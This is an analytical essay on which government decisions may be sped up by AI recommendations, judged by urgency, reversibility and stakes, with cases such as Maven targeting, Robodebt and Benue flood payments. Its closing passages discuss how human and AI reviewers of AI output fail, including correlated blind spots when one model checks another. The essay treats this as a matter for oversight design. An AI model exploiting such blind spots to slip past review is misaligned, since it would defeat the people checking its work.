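# Urgency, reversibility and stakes as tests for which government decisions AI may speed up

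## Fast and slow uses of AI recommendations in government

Governments now receive recommendations from artificial intelligence (AI) systems on matters as different as who qualifies for health insurance and which building an aircraft should strike. Officials can act on such a recommendation at once, with no human review or only a brief check (fast adoption), or accountable people can first examine the reasons and the alternatives (slow deliberation). Waiting may lose officials the chance to prevent a harm, but if they act at once, they may carry out a mistake that a few hours of review would have caught.

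One proposal for choosing between fast and slow uses of AI recommendations is to sort government decisions by urgency, reversibility and stakes. The proposal is easier to judge if one knows what AI speeds up and how much room different arrangements leave for human judgment.

### Gathering, choosing and acting

An AI system can save time at several points in a decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that a machine can take over from a person: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. The first two are similar enough to treat as one, which leaves gathering, choosing and acting.

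The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and operations, speeds up the steps from finding a target to ordering a strike. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in drone and satellite video, an algorithm ranks the forces available for a strike, and a user can order the strike from the same screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS. The largest time saving may come in gathering data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, has said that before such tools, analysts spent about 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it.

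Gathering information faster need not shorten the time spent deciding. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now see them within minutes, with targets already marked. A commander can use the hours saved to deliberate or to act sooner. Human review shrinks only if choosing and acting also speed up. Stanley's summary of the aim, "making better decisions faster", blurs the important distinction between gathering information faster and deciding faster.

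### Four ways to handle a recommendation

Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, set out a scale of human control over weapons in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). At the highest level of control, a person deliberates before any attack. At the next three levels, a person chooses from a list of targets, approves a single target, or has a short time to veto an attack. At the lowest, a program selects the target and attacks with nobody involved. If choosing from a list counts as approval, the scale has four levels, which fit civil decisions as well as military ones.

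Under automatic execution, software output takes effect without anyone deciding the individual case. Something close to this happened in 2023, when US states rechecked who was still eligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. According to *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies*, written by University of Maryland law professor Diane Hoffmann for the Petrie-Flom Center, states relied on algorithms to determine eligibility, and programming errors, flawed data and weak oversight led to hundreds of thousands of improper removals. These programs followed hand-written rules, so the case is poor evidence about the judgment of current AI models. It is better evidence of how widely an automated error can spread, because one faulty rule affected everyone whose file met it.

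A second arrangement, usually called human on the loop, lets the system act unless a supervising person stops it. Sharkey's example is the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three aircrew. He blames the demand for a fast veto. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, sees more merit in the arrangement because it keeps the machine's speed while still letting a person intervene. In some settings, it is doubtful that the person really can. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* points out that people who supervise largely autonomous systems grow bored and stop paying attention, and that many systems run too fast for anyone to challenge them. Much depends on the length of the veto period. A missile crew may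 have seconds, while a tax office could give its staff thirty days to stop an automatic refund, and that kind of veto might work quite well.

If a person holds only a veto, an action goes ahead unless that person objects. Requiring human approval of each case, known as human in the loop, reverses this default, so nothing happens until a person approves. Maven works this way in the Pentagon's public demonstrations, with a user selecting the target and ordering the strike. Annett credits this arrangement with legal clarity and control over escalation.

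Approval may add little, however, if it is very quick. Sharkey cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings with an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and not look for evidence against it. An official who approves a recommendation every twenty seconds is therefore practising fast adoption, even though a person is formally in the loop.

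The slowest arrangement treats the AI system as one adviser among several, and people deliberate before they decide. For example, the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade* reports that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates named a National Artificial Intelligence System as an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. The system is to analyse decisions as ministers take them and give technical advice. The announcement contains no rule on how much weight the advice should carry, so ministers could in principle deliberate over it for weeks or adopt it within the meeting.

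### Government use in 2025 and 2026

The most striking official claims about speed are military. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in May that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's area, which covers the Middle East, had fallen from weeks to hours. The Maven system had more than 50,000 users by then. Elsewhere in the testimony he said targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds". He may have been describing different steps, but he gave no method for either figure, and both come from the office that runs the system. By September, Defense One reported, every US combatant command used Maven and the Pentagon was extending it to logistics, supply chains and budgeting. A single platform now serves decisions with very different deadlines, since officials can debate a budget for months but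 may have only minutes to act on a moving target.

The US government publishes a yearly inventory of its civilian AI uses. It listed 3,611 for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447 of these, more than any other agency and up from 271 a year earlier. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt from reporting. The overall growth rate is less certain than the total. Government Executive puts it at 105 percent, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69 percent because it uses a higher count for 2024.

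Such a count doesn't show how fast agencies act on what the systems recommend. Common uses include summarising text, finding patterns in data and running chatbots, which mostly speed up gathering information. Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of the uses whose stage agencies disclosed were still in pilot or not yet deployed. Agencies labelled 445 uses "high-impact", a category for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reported that the health department applied the label to only two of its own uses, and that several outside experts doubted the number could be that low. Taken at face value, the inventory suggests that in most civil uses AI informs officials' decisions and does not replace them, but it relies on what agencies choose to report about themselves.

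The Emirates' plans go further. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* sets a target of moving half of government sectors and services within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. The stated purpose is "autonomous execution and decision-making", and the government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the technology. The cabinet has also approved a list of services for the first phase, according to the Dubai Media Office. The shift itself is still only a target, but the government has now announced uses of AI at both ends of the range, from advising the cabinet to carrying out public services.

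### The proposal, and two cases

There is pressure to make everything faster. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander responsible for the alliance's transformation, told reporters at a Paris summit in 2025, "If you do not adapt at speed and at scale, you die," according to Defense News. Hoffmann, by contrast, thinks that health agencies should first ask whether a given decision should involve AI at all. She complains that existing impact assessments take the use of AI for granted and only try to reduce its risks.

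The proposal to sort decisions lies between these positions. Governments would act quickly on an AI recommendation when delay is harmful and errors can be undone, and deliberate when an error would be grave and permanent. Canada already applies part of this idea by grading its automated decisions partly on how reversible their effects are.

Judging decisions by urgency, reversibility and stakes differs from sorting them by difficulty. *Decision-Making and AI in Public Service* (Pardo and Bray, 2023) divides public decisions into those that law and policy tightly prescribe, those that are more open-ended, and those, such as climate policy, where people disagree on the goal. The tightly prescribed ones look the most suitable for AI, because an agency can compare the machine's answers with those that officials would give. Medicaid eligibility is one of these, but a patient who wrongly loses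 insurance may miss treatment that cannot be made up later. Even a decision that follows a simple rule can do permanent damage when it is wrong, which is a reason to consider the consequences of error separately from the complexity of the question.

A flood payment in Nigeria shows the benefit of acting quickly on a forecast. In July 2025 aid agencies approved a plan for floods on the Benue River, with money set aside and forecast thresholds fixed in advance. On 8 September the forecast crossed the threshold, which WFP, the UN's food agency, gives as a predicted flow of at least 3,132 cubic metres per second at Wuroboki within five days. This released 7 million dollars, and within 72 hours WFP had sent cash to more than 83,500 people, according to the Anticipation Hub (2025), a platform for this kind of aid. The aid worker Oni, in *Seeing the difference anticipatory action makes*, instead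 reports that 73,000 people were paid in the 72 hours and another 10,000 over the following days, all before the flooding began.

UN funds supplied the money for this release, and the forecast behind it came from a hydrological model called GloFAS, so this was not quite a government acting on an AI recommendation. Google's *Advanced Flood Hub features for aid organizations and governments* describes an aid organisation working in the same state that used Google's AI flood forecasts in the trigger for its own payments to 3,000 households. A ministry could readily do the same.

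Slow deliberation once the forecast came in would have defeated the purpose. The charity GiveDirectly learned this in another Nigerian state, where its 2022 pilot could send money only after major flooding had hit. The cost of a false alarm is modest. Nobody can undo the payment, since families will have spent the cash, but the planners know in advance the most they can lose, and the money still reaches poor households. It also matters that people had deliberated over the thresholds and the sums in July, and left only the trigger to the forecast.

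If an AI system advised a government to declare war, even with the same confidence as a good flood forecast, nearly all the reasons for acting quickly on the Benue would be missing. Deaths could not be reversed if the advice proved wrong, the other side would respond in ways that a later apology could not undo, and no budget would cap the loss. A few days of debate would usually do little harm by comparison, and debate is valuable in itself because it obliges leaders to give their reasons to the people who will do the fighting. The US Constitution gives the power to declare war to Congress, where several hundred members have to debate and vote. Congress can act quickly when it must, and it declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The forces under attack had already fired back by then, because they did not need a declaration to defend themselves.

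It seems wrong for a government to decide on war and flood relief at the same speed. Always acting at once would mean going to war on the basis of a forecast, while always deliberating first would delay flood relief until people had already lost their homes. AI might still help with a decision about war by assembling intelligence or testing a plan's assumptions, as long as the government takes its time over the choice itself.

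These cases are easy because urgency and reversibility favour the same approach. In other cases they conflict. Suppose an engineer at a failing dam has an hour to open the gates. Opening them will drown a village, and keeping them shut may drown the city downstream. An AI model recommends opening them. The urgency favours acting on the recommendation at once, but an error would be grave and permanent, which favours deliberating first. The proposal in its plain form supports both responses and leaves open which should take priority when a decision is both urgent and irreversible.

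## What makes a decision reversible

The engineer at the failing dam can close the gates a few minutes after opening them, but that will not restore a village the water has already destroyed. Whether the decision counts as reversible depends on whether it is judged by the position of the gates or by the damage from the flood.

"Irreversible" is also hard to define because, as the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, time only runs forward, so any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough. A government that builds a highway in May can tear it up later, but it can't go back and use the land for something else that May. If the word covered cases like this, every decision would be irreversible and the criterion would be useless for telling decisions apart. Sunstein thinks environmentalists mean something more specific, a large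 and lasting change for the worse. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed how environmental researchers use the term and found that it can express a value judgment as well as describe a change.

A decision is reversible to the degree that people can undo its effects fully, cheaply and soon, including its effects on everyone it touches and not just on the agency that made it. For sorting decisions, this definition should leave out the size of the harm, because stakes are already a separate criterion. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, as Sunstein says, but calls for no special precautions. A flood that damages five hundred homes is a disaster even if builders can repair them all within two years.

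### Four kinds of undoing

Officials who call a decision reversible may mean that they can restore the earlier state of affairs, restore people's earlier options, compensate those they harmed, or repeal the decision in law. These often go together. For example, if a tax office corrects a wrong bill before anyone has paid it, nothing else needs to be put right. But any one of the four can succeed while the other three fail.

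Repeal is the form of reversal that a government controls most completely, because it takes only a vote or a signature. But if a court quashes a conviction after the state has executed the prisoner, it removes only the conviction's legal force. The court cannot restore the prisoner's life or the choices he would have had, and no one can compensate him.

A decision can do permanent harm even if the earlier state is restored. Suppose police hold a man for a week because of a false face-recognition match, then release him. He gets back his home, job and liberty. But if his mother died that week, he lost the chance to be with her, and no sum of money would make up for that. The detention order also expired before anyone could cancel it.

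A decision can be reversible in the sense that the same options become available again, even if most of its effects remain. An immigration office that wrongly refuses a student a visa may be free to grant her one the following year. But the refusal stays on her file, nobody compensates her for the lost year, and the job she had lined up has gone to someone else. Economists usually have this sense of reversibility in mind. Sunstein retells a 1974 example from Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in which an authority must choose whether to keep a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. Keeping the forest leaves the authority free to log it later, whereas clearing it removes the choice. Arrow and Fisher argued that the authority should subtract the value of the lost options from the expected benefits of logging, an idea that later grew into a theory of the value of waiting for information.

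Compensation alone can also work, but only for some people. If a city demolishes the wrong house, repealing the demolition order afterwards achieves nothing, but a landlord who owned the house purely as an investment may be no worse off if the city pays him its full value and the lost rent. A family who had lived there for three generations would still be much worse off after the same payment.

Sunstein calls losses like the family's incommensurable. He means that money doesn't replace them, not that they are infinitely bad, since people trade such things against money every day. His main example is an extinct species. In the later *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he adds that outsiders may never know whether they have offered enough. This is a difficulty for governments, which are usually the outsiders and the ones who set the amount.

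In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, the economist Verbruggen (2013) asks how far something else can substitute for what people lost, which he says depends on whether they valued the thing itself or the function it served. A new bridge replaces an old one if people only want to cross the river, but it does not replace a medieval bridge that the town loved. An agency will tend to count functions, because it can supply those, so it may sincerely report that it has undone a harm when the people who suffered it disagree.

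### Degrees of reversibility

Government decisions range from a wrong bill, which is easy to reverse, to an execution, which is not reversible at all. For the cases in between, Sunstein suggests asking what it costs to reverse an effect instead of whether people can reverse it. Even a felled forest can grow back if someone pays for it and waits. Verbruggen's scale runs from flexibility through rigidity and preclusion, where an option has closed, to absolute irreversibility. He places a decision on this scale by how long its impacts last, what it costs to revoke, and how good the substitutes are. For government decisions, these criteria can conveniently be restated as the share of the effect that people can undo, the cost of undoing it, and the time this takes.

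Of the three measures, time has the strongest influence on the others. Imagine that a welfare office wrongly stops payments of 800 dollars a month to a thousand people. If it finds the mistake within two days, it can restore nearly everything with some staff time. After six months it owes 4.8 million dollars in arrears. It can pay that, but by then perhaps forty families have lost their homes, and other tenants have moved in. The office can now undo a smaller share of the decision's effects, and at a higher cost, although the original decision was the same. Verbruggen treats the cost of revoking an action as changing over time. Officials who describe a kind of decision as reversible ought to say how long it stays reversible.

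Anyone who calls a decision reversible should also specify for whom. The office in the example can return fully to its earlier position once it has paid the arrears, but an evicted family may never return to theirs. An average over everyone affected would hide this, since 960 of the thousand people may have recovered well.

It isn't obvious how to combine share, cost and time into a single score. Undoing 95 percent of a harm in a year may be better or worse than undoing 70 percent of it in a day, depending on what remains and who has to live with it. Verbruggen thinks cost-benefit analysis works well for simpler problems but falters when people have to trade off things that have no price. Keeping the three figures separate seems safer, at least when the remaining harm affects someone's health or home.

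### Noticing the error

Even a cheap and complete remedy is useless while nobody knows that anything is wrong. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, included the discovery of mistakes in his account of good decisions about technology. He called a decision highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only minor damage that they can undo quickly and cheaply.

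*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains the dilemma now named after Collingridge. People know too little about a new technology's harms early on to regulate it well, because the effects only appear once the technology has spread. By then, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. Collingridge's answer was to stop trying to predict the effects, choose technologies that people can correct later, and keep a range of alternatives available. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, critically review his work in light of current concerns about accountability in innovation. Accountability matters to the discovery of errors because an error will continue if the only people who learn of it have no duty or power to act on it.

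Some errors are much harder to discover than others. If a parole board follows an AI recommendation to release a prisoner who then commits a robbery, the board will hear about it. If it follows a recommendation to keep a harmless prisoner locked up, nobody finds out what he would have done if released. The decision looks reversible because the board could release him at any time, but it will probably never have a reason to. The same problem arises when an algorithm never selects a company for a contract or never shortlists an applicant.

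Adopting decisions quickly makes it more important to discover errors afterwards, because it removes a chance for a person to catch them before they do harm. An agency that wants to act at once on reversible decisions needs another way to find its mistakes. It could review a random sample of cases in full afterwards, including those in which nobody complained. The time needed to undo an error includes the time until someone notices it and the time until someone with authority agrees to act, as well as the repair time, which is the only part officials tend to quote.

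### The Robodebt scheme

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, which the public called Robodebt, to reclaim welfare it believed it had overpaid. Like the Medicaid programs, the system followed fixed rules and used no modern AI model, but it is one of the best-documented cases of a government acting on a machine's output on a large scale and then trying to undo the results.

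The system's error was to spread a person's income for a period, as recorded by the tax office, evenly over every fortnight in that period. It then compared this assumed income with what the person had reported at the time. Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she drew benefits for the other half. The system would assign her 1,000 dollars for every fortnight of the year, so she would appear to have hidden income in the thirteen fortnights when she earned nothing. Unless she could explain the discrepancy, the government would declare a debt and collect it from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account.

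The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of its judgment in a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

Repeal went about as well as it could. The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging, the court declared the decisions behind them invalid, and the government promised to withdraw them all. By the time of the 2021 settlement, the government had also refunded 707.9 million dollars, or 94 percent of what it had collected. On these figures alone, the scheme might seem largely reversible.

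Reversing it has been expensive and slow, however. The government paid 112 million dollars in the 2021 settlement, on top of the refunds. In June 2026, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved a second settlement of up to 548.5 million dollars, of which 475 million is for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. Together the settlements come to about 88 cents for every dollar the government wrongly took, not counting what it spent on its own lawyers or on working out the refunds. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* states that payments to people who chose an individual assessment of their losses should begin in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme started.

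Some of the harm cannot be reversed. In 2021 a mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded a debt which, she said, he did not owe. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later found at least three known suicides as a result of the scheme and was confident that there had been others, according to the BBC's *Robodebt*. The second settlement includes people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed materially to the death. It caps compensation for psychiatric injury at 50,000 dollars. Beach, the judge who approved it, wrote that no amount of money could be adequate for the suffering, which he called "immeasurable and ongoing".

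The scheme lasted over four years even though people noticed the error. Government lawyers warned in late 2014, before it began, that averaging might not comply with the law. The cabinet proposal left out this advice and didn't mention averaging, so ministers approved the scheme after deliberating rather quickly on a false description. Tribunals then rejected averaging in case after case. Beach thought it was certainly clear by 2017 that averaging was unlawful, more than two years before the government stopped. Osborne, in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*, reports the commission's finding that deaths may have led officials to review the individual cases but never led to a substantive review of the scheme.

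Each warning reached someone, but nobody who could stop the scheme did. To address this, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that frontline staff have a proper channel for reporting problems, that senior officials hear of tribunal rulings that raise significant legal issues, and that the government consider a body with the power to audit automated decisions. These reforms would shorten the time between noticing an error and acting on it, which would have helped the people in the scheme more than a larger refund.

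### Small steps that add up

A single Robodebt notice looked fairly harmless. The recipient could send in payslips or appeal, and the government could pay back the money. An official who judged one notice at a time by whether it could be reversed would have approved nearly all of them, and would have missed the harm that 433,000 notices could do together.

The economist Alfred Kahn described a related pattern in 1966 and called it the tyranny of small decisions. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, where he taught at Cornell University. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the train was the only reliable way into town in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so travellers used it only when they couldn't go by car, bus or plane. The line didn't earn enough to survive and closed in May 1959, which dismayed the people who had often chosen not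 to take it. Each of those choices was reversible on its own, since someone who drove one day could take the train the next, but together they led to the line's closure, after which nobody could go back to the train.

Kahn's diagnosis applies to governments too, although he was writing about a market failure and a railway could in principle be rebuilt. Nobody asked the travellers whether they wanted Ithaca to have a railway. According to a summary by Living Economics, the pattern Kahn described breaks only if people can choose among all the alternatives in one large bundle. Suppose a planning office lets an AI system settle minor applications, then slightly larger ones, and doesn't replace the planners who retire. The office can overrule the system in any given case, but after ten years it may have nobody left who knows how to decide a case without it, even though no one chose that outcome.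 To judge whether such a change is reversible, the office would have to ask at the start whether it wants to end up dependent on the system.

A project can also become hard to reverse even when the agency running it is legally free to stop. Sunstein discusses a 1989 opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, on US agencies that start building before they have studied the environmental effects. Breyer observed that officials are much less willing to abandon a nearly finished project than one they have just begun, partly because of an instinct against tearing down what people have built. A study completed after construction is well underway may therefore change nothing. A pilot program for an AI system has the same problem if the agency has already dismissed the staff it would need to return to the old process and signed contracts that make returning difficult.

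The risk of permanent harm also grows with the number of automated actions. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, note that if each action has a probability *p* of causing an irreversible loss, the probability of at least one such loss in *N* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a risk of one in ten thousand per action, the chance is about 10 percent after a thousand actions and 63 percent after ten thousand. Much of the paper's larger theory is speculative, but this part is ordinary probability. An agency with a very low error rate can still expect an irreversible loss if it automates enough actions.

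The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they often are not when one program makes all the decisions, as in Robodebt. When errors are linked, the chance of any error may be lower than the formula gives, but when errors do occur, there are thousands of them. Whether or not errors are linked, it makes sense to judge the reversibility of the whole series of decisions and to limit how many an agency makes before someone checks the results.

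### Replies from other states

Harm can also come from the response to a decision. In dealings between states, a government may do something it could easily reverse, and another government may respond with something nobody can reverse.

In July 1914, Tsar Nicholas II approved the general mobilisation of the Russian army, withdrew his approval the same evening, and gave it again the next day. Mobilisation was reversible, since the soldiers could have gone home. But Germany's war plan depended on Russia mobilising slowly, and Germany declared war on 1 August. After that, the tsar could still have cancelled his order, but it would have made little difference.

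Shu and Wei's definition of a hard-to-reverse decision includes strategic costs as well as physical, legal, financial and political ones, and the example suggests that it should. A government assessing whether it can undo an alert, a blockade or the expulsion of diplomats should consider the likely responses. If it counted every possible response, hardly any act of foreign policy would qualify as reversible, so it should ask how probable a grave response is and whether the other side would have time to see the act withdrawn before responding. That time may be very short if both governments act immediately on their AI systems' recommendations. Under international law, states should choose reversible countermeasures where they can, but this rule does not restrain the state that responds to them.

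Sometimes a government is better off with a decision that it cannot easily take back. Sunstein gives the example of a country that commits in advance to respond to a terrorist attack, because the commitment may deter terrorists. Similarly, an enemy has little reason to put down its weapons if the government can cancel its ceasefire offer the next morning. In such cases the decision works partly because it is hard to reverse, so a low score for reversibility is a reason to think carefully but not necessarily a reason to reject the decision.

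### Irreversible inaction

A government should not always wait when a decision would be hard to undo. Circumstances change while officials deliberate, and the outcome of not acting may be as permanent as the action they are considering.

Stopping a project can also cause irreversible harm, as American courts found in disputes over forests. Some of them used to presume that a breach of environmental law threatened irreparable damage, so they would normally order the project to stop. Sunstein describes the exception they had to make. If a court blocked a logging road, foresters might be unable to remove diseased trees, and the infection could spread through the national forests. Sunstein concludes that officials often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and have to compare how likely and how large the permanent losses are on each side.

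In climate policy, too, both waiting and acting can have effects that are hard to reverse. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a decade of waiting for better evidence adds warming that later governments cannot easily remove. But money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, and a shift to nuclear power may bring permanent risks. Fisher, Arrow's co-author, wrote that in the abstract it is unclear whether irreversibility favours investing sooner or later. Because irreversibility alone could support either side, Sunstein compares the losses, and he thinks that for climate change the losses from waiting are greater.

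A simple check is whether the government could take the same action next week, on the same terms. If it could, it can wait without losing the option, and it may learn something in the meantime. A parliament that puts off a vote on a new museum can hold the vote later. The cash payments before the floods on the Benue fail this check, because a family cannot use the money to move its grain and animals once the water has taken them. An official who waits in such a case has in effect decided not to act, whether or not anyone recorded a decision.

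The two sides of a decision can also differ in who bears the permanent loss. Sunstein warns that the burden of preserving everyone else's flexibility may fall on the people least able to bear it. Suppose a benefits office holds every claim for a month of careful review, including those that its AI system recommends approving. The delay protects public money, but the office could recover most of what it paid by mistake. Meanwhile, applicants go a month without income, and some of them will lose a home or their health. It would make more sense for the office to approve claims quickly and refuse them slowly, because a wrong approval is usually easier to undo than a wrong refusal. An agency that labelled all its benefit decisions "reversible", or all of them "irreversible", would miss this difference.

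Neither of the choices facing the engineer at the dam is reversible, so she can't use reversibility to decide between them. But she does have reason to look for a third, such as opening the gates partway while the village evacuates, which would keep some of her options open a little longer. If there is none, she has an hour to compare how many people each choice puts at risk and judge how far she can trust the AI model's forecast.

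## What makes a decision urgent

Whether a decision is urgent depends on how the time available compares with the time needed to check it. Suppose an engineer at a dam has an hour to decide. Her decision is urgent if checking it would take a day, but not if it would take ten minutes.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this comparison as a ratio. He writes about how far AI systems should act alone in computer security, but the ratio works for other decisions too:

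urgency ratio = decision window ÷ time needed for a competent review

The decision window is the time left before delay causes serious loss or closes off an option. Officials can finish a review and still act in time only if the window is longer than the review takes. The shorter the window is relative to the review, the more urgent the decision.

### Working out the ratio

Suppose the engineer needs 40 minutes to check the AI model's forecast against the gauges upstream and to telephone the village. She has 60 minutes, but the gates take 15 minutes to open. That leaves her 45 minutes to decide, and lowers the ratio of time available to time needed from 1.5 to about 1.1. If only a regional director may authorise the release, and he takes 20 minutes to reach, the review takes an hour and the ratio falls to 0.75. She can then no longer finish the review in time, even though the water is rising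 no faster.

The same calculation applies, in days, to the cash payments on the Benue River. The forecast covered up to five days and the payments took about three, which left two. If families needed a day to move their grain and animals, the agencies had one day to decide. If a competent review of the thresholds, the sums and the list of recipients takes ten days, the ratio of available time to review time was 0.1 in September. In July, when the agencies did deliberate, the forecast was still at least five weeks from crossing the threshold, so the ratio was at least 3.5.

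An agency can make any decision look unhurried by assuming a very short review. If an official approves each recommendation in twenty seconds, a one-hour window is 180 times the review time, but that ratio is meaningless if twenty seconds is too short to notice a mistake. Ghanem suggests planting known errors among the cases and measuring how many a reviewer catches unaided. The time needed for a competent review is then how long trained reviewers take to catch most of the planted errors.

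He also recommends watching how long the queue is. If a caseworker needs ten minutes per case and each case can wait eight hours, the ratio for a single case is 48. But if 200 cases arrive at once, the last review finishes after more than 33 hours, and the ratio for that case is about 0.24. More staff would make that case less urgent.

The window is usually an estimate. If forecasters think the dam could fail in half an hour to two hours, the engineer's ratio is also a range, and how cautiously she should read it depends on what happens if she runs out of time.

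A ratio below 1 rules out a full review beforehand, but it doesn't make the AI system's recommendation any more likely to be right. Ghanem thinks officials can then either let the system act within limits that an accountable person set in advance, or not automate the action. He rejects hurried approval of each action as theatre. This seems slightly too strict, because a ten-minute check may be enough to find a broken gauge, even if a full review takes forty. A short check is useful if officials know which errors it catches and don't mistake it for the full review.

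### Urgency, importance and haste

Decisions are often urgent without being important, or important without being urgent. In a 1954 speech, President Eisenhower quoted a former college president as saying that urgent problems are not important and important ones are never urgent, though the dam is a counterexample. A pension reform may affect millions of people for decades, yet a parliament that takes another year over it usually loses little. A clerk who has until noon to claim a refund on the department's unused train tickets faces a more urgent but much less important decision. The stakes test already covers importance, and counting it again under urgency would push governments to act fastest on the decisions that most need thought.

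Haste means acting before a review is complete when there is still time to complete it. The Australian cabinet approved the Robodebt scheme quickly and without seeing the legal advice against it. The overpayments the cabinet hoped to recover had already happened, so another month of review would have done little harm compared with what followed.

The decision window depends on what happens if an official waits, and getting a recommendation faster doesn't shorten it. But AI systems may make haste more tempting. If a recommendation arrives in four seconds, an official who spends two days on it may feel that she is holding things up, and her manager may agree.

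### Who sets the deadline

Deadlines differ in who can move them. No one can postpone a flood, but the water won't rise faster because officials have started a review, so earlier warnings and better preparation reliably gain them time.

Adversaries, by contrast, choose deadlines that hurt their targets. An attacker may prefer a fast missile because it leaves the defenders only minutes to think. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, gives a financial example. If a government warns another state that it is about to freeze that state's assets, the warning itself creates a deadline, because the state can empty its bank accounts before the freeze begins. An adversary can also fake a deadline. Someone who wanted to cut a hospital off from a government network could imitate an attack from the hospital's address so that an automatic defence blocks the hospital. For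 this reason, Ghanem asks separately how much time there is and whether an adversary could have shaped the information behind an action.

Legal deadlines bind the people subject to them, but the legislature that set a deadline can change it. A department that files its appeal a day late may lose the right to appeal, however good its case. The European Union, by contrast, was able to move its own deadline. Duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and the national authorities were late. In July 2026 EU legislators therefore postponed the duties to December 2027 for systems in listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, had to take effect "as a matter of urgency" on the third day after publication, because the date the legislators had originally set was so close.

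Many legal deadlines protect people, so governments should not extend them whenever they want more time. For example, a limit on how long police may hold a suspect without charge makes the decision to charge urgent. If the government lengthened the limit to allow a more careful review, the suspect would spend the extra time in custody.

Governments can most easily move the deadlines they choose for themselves. A minister who has promised a decision by Friday can say on Friday that she needs another week. She may be embarrassed, but embarrassment isn't the kind of serious loss that makes a decision urgent. If hospitals or businesses have planned around the promised date, their losses from the delay do count.

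In practice, the causes of urgency mix. The engineer has only an hour to decide because of the storm, but perhaps also because the owner postponed repairs for ten years. Knowing this gives her no more time, so she should decide as if nobody were at fault. Whoever reviews the emergency afterwards should look closely at why time was short, because an office that is always short of time may be failing to plan or, as a later section discusses, claiming urgency to avoid scrutiny.

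### How AI changes the time available

AI can give people more time to decide by alerting them to a problem sooner. Suppose that a rival's troops need ten hours to reach a border town, and that evacuating the residents takes two. If satellite images reach the commander five hours after the troops set off, she has three hours to decide. A competent review takes four hours, so the ratio of time available to time needed is 0.75. If an AI system delivers marked images within ten minutes of the troops' departure, she has nearly eight hours and the ratio rises to about 2.

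Suppose the rival also adopts AI, plans its movements faster, and gets its troops to the town in five hours. The commander's window shrinks to less than three hours and her ratio to about 0.7, slightly worse than before either side had AI. She could respond by shortening her review and acting sooner, which would put the rival under the same pressure. Both sides could end up with faster systems and less time to think, even though neither wanted that.

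The same tools can therefore give one government more time to act and another less. Ghanem reports on the final round of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which AI systems working without human help found 54 of the 63 software flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems produced accepted repairs for 68 percent of the flaws they found. A government that uses such tools to find a flaw in its tax system can repair it before anyone attacks. But an attacker with similar tools may find the flaw first, and the government may then have only hours to respond instead of the months it once had.

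AI can also raise the ratio by making reviews shorter. An assistant that gathers the relevant files and points out contradictions may cut a four-hour review to one hour without lowering its quality. Quality is harder to preserve if one AI model checks another, because similar models may make similar mistakes. To measure this, Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the first model's own errors that the checker misses by the share of independently planted errors that it misses. If a checker misses 10 percent of the planted errors but 30 percent of the first model's, the result is 3, and the check is much weaker than it looks. He expects results above 1 when two models have similar training, but presents this as a hypothesis to test.

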